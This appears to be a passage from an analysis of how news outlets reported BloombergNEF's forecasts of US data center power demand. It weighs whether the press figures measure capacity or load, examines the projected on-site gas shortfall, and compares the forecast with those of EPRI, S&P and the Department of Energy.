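The other two records, 10 GW and 7.1 GW, could both be right if the grid connected 10 GW of data center capacity in its record year, with an expected load of 7.1 GW. The second figure is 71% of the first, almost exactly the ratio of peak load to capacity that PJM uses in its forecasts. The table shows what each interpretation implies for the 147 GW that the base case adds by 2035.

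| | BloombergNEF's summary | Press figures, if they are capacity | Press figures, if they are load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connections over ten years | 100 GW | 71 GW | 71 GW of load, or 100 GW of capacity |
| On-site gas | 48 GW needed | 57 GW expected (derived) | 14 GW of load, or 20 GW of capacity, expected (derived) |
| Shortfall in 2035 | None, if developers build the gas plants | 19 GW | 19 GW of load, or 27 GW of capacity |

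If the press figures measure load, the summary's 48 GW would be the sum of the 20 GW of on-site capacity that BloombergNEF expects and the 27 GW shortfall, with the 1 GW difference due to rounding. The close match could be a coincidence.

卜's story has a clue to how BloombergNEF calculated the shortfall. It says the estimate assumes supply from on-site gas pipes, probably a mistranslation of "pipeline" in the sense of planned projects. If so, BloombergNEF subtracted the on-site gas plants it expects developers to finish. By July it could match about 69 GW of announced plants to a start-up date. The 57 GW in the table would be 82% of that, and 20 GW would be 29%. BloombergNEF doesn't publish its completion rates for gas plants, so either figure is possible.

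The firm may also have corrected its record after Bloomberg's story appeared. Its published figures fit 10 GW better than 7.1 GW as a measure of capacity, because they show US data centers growing from almost 35 GW in 2024 to 47 GW at the end of 2025. Part of that 12 GW increase probably comes from sites the firm had missed earlier, and some of the new sites may have run on their own power. Only the full report would show whether the 7.1 GW is an older record, a measure of load or a mistake. Without it, the summary's 48 GW can't reliably be subtracted from a calculation that starts with 7.1 GW a year.

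Oladimeji called the 19 GW a "generation gap", which suggests a lack of power plants, but the calculation assumes a limit on how fast the grid can connect data centers, which more power plants alone wouldn't remove. Krawczyk described the on-site gas turbines as belonging to hyperscalers, although BloombergNEF expects other developers to build about three quarters of the new capacity.

### Context that reporters added

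Tom's Hardware warned readers that BloombergNEF had raised its forecast because of new projects in the pipeline, not capacity under construction. It inferred from the December edition that many of those projects were speculative. Inside Climate News had stronger evidence from the July briefing, where BloombergNEF's analysts said most of the newly added project capacity was at an early stage, with few details available.

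A speculative pipeline doesn't make the 194 GW equally speculative, because BloombergNEF has already allowed for projects that fail.

The briefing also gave some support to the forecast. Inside Climate News reported that Limandibhratha counted 20 data centers canceled in 2026, far fewer than were going ahead, and considered public opposition a minor factor so far. But a count of sites doesn't show how much capacity developers canceled.

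Comparisons with other forecasters were rarer and less reliable. Tom's Hardware and 钟 correctly reported that S&P had raised its forecast by more than a third, but they also reported that EPRI had more than doubled its 2024 estimate. EPRI put the increase at about 60%, and its new range is only about 1.9 times as high as even its oldest 2024 range.

*AI Could Consume 20% of U.S. Electricity by 2035, BloombergNEF Reports* cites a Department of Energy figure of more than 80 GW of new data center capacity in the next decade. BloombergNEF expects 147 GW over about the same period, but the article doesn't mention the difference.

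Utility Dive gave the most useful context by reporting both the 100 GW range among forecasters and BloombergNEF's underestimate for 2025.

### Aggressive or conservative

In December 2025, Utility Dive called BloombergNEF's forecast of 106 GW for 2035 "one of the more aggressive load growth estimates to date", while Axios and Marshall considered it conservative.

Utility Dive made the forecast look higher by comparing it with a 2024 figure from another source. It cited the fuel cell maker Bloom Energy's figure of about 25 GW for US capacity in 2024, which implies more than fourfold growth by 2035. BloombergNEF's own figure for 2024, almost 35 GW, implies threefold growth.

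The article also compared the 106 GW, a total for 2035, with increases expected by 2030. The Department of Energy expected data centers to need 50 GW of new peak capacity, and the Grid Strategies study projected 65 to 90 GW of load growth. BloombergNEF's December forecast implied about 38 GW of new capacity by 2030, less than either projection, so "conservative" was the better description, at least for 2030. Utility Dive had a point about 2035, since few analysts had published firm forecasts that far ahead.

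Opinions varied more widely by July 2026. IT之家 suggested that the new figures might still be too low because forecasters kept raising their estimates. Those increases show that earlier forecasts missed projects, but not that the next revision will also be upward.

Gearino called the projected growth "insane" in Inside Climate News, citing public opposition, the difficulty of supplying enough power, and AI companies' uncertain revenue. BloombergNEF's forecast allows for limited energy supply, and its build rates reflect past cancellations, but its public summary doesn't discuss whether AI companies will earn enough to pay for the data centers.
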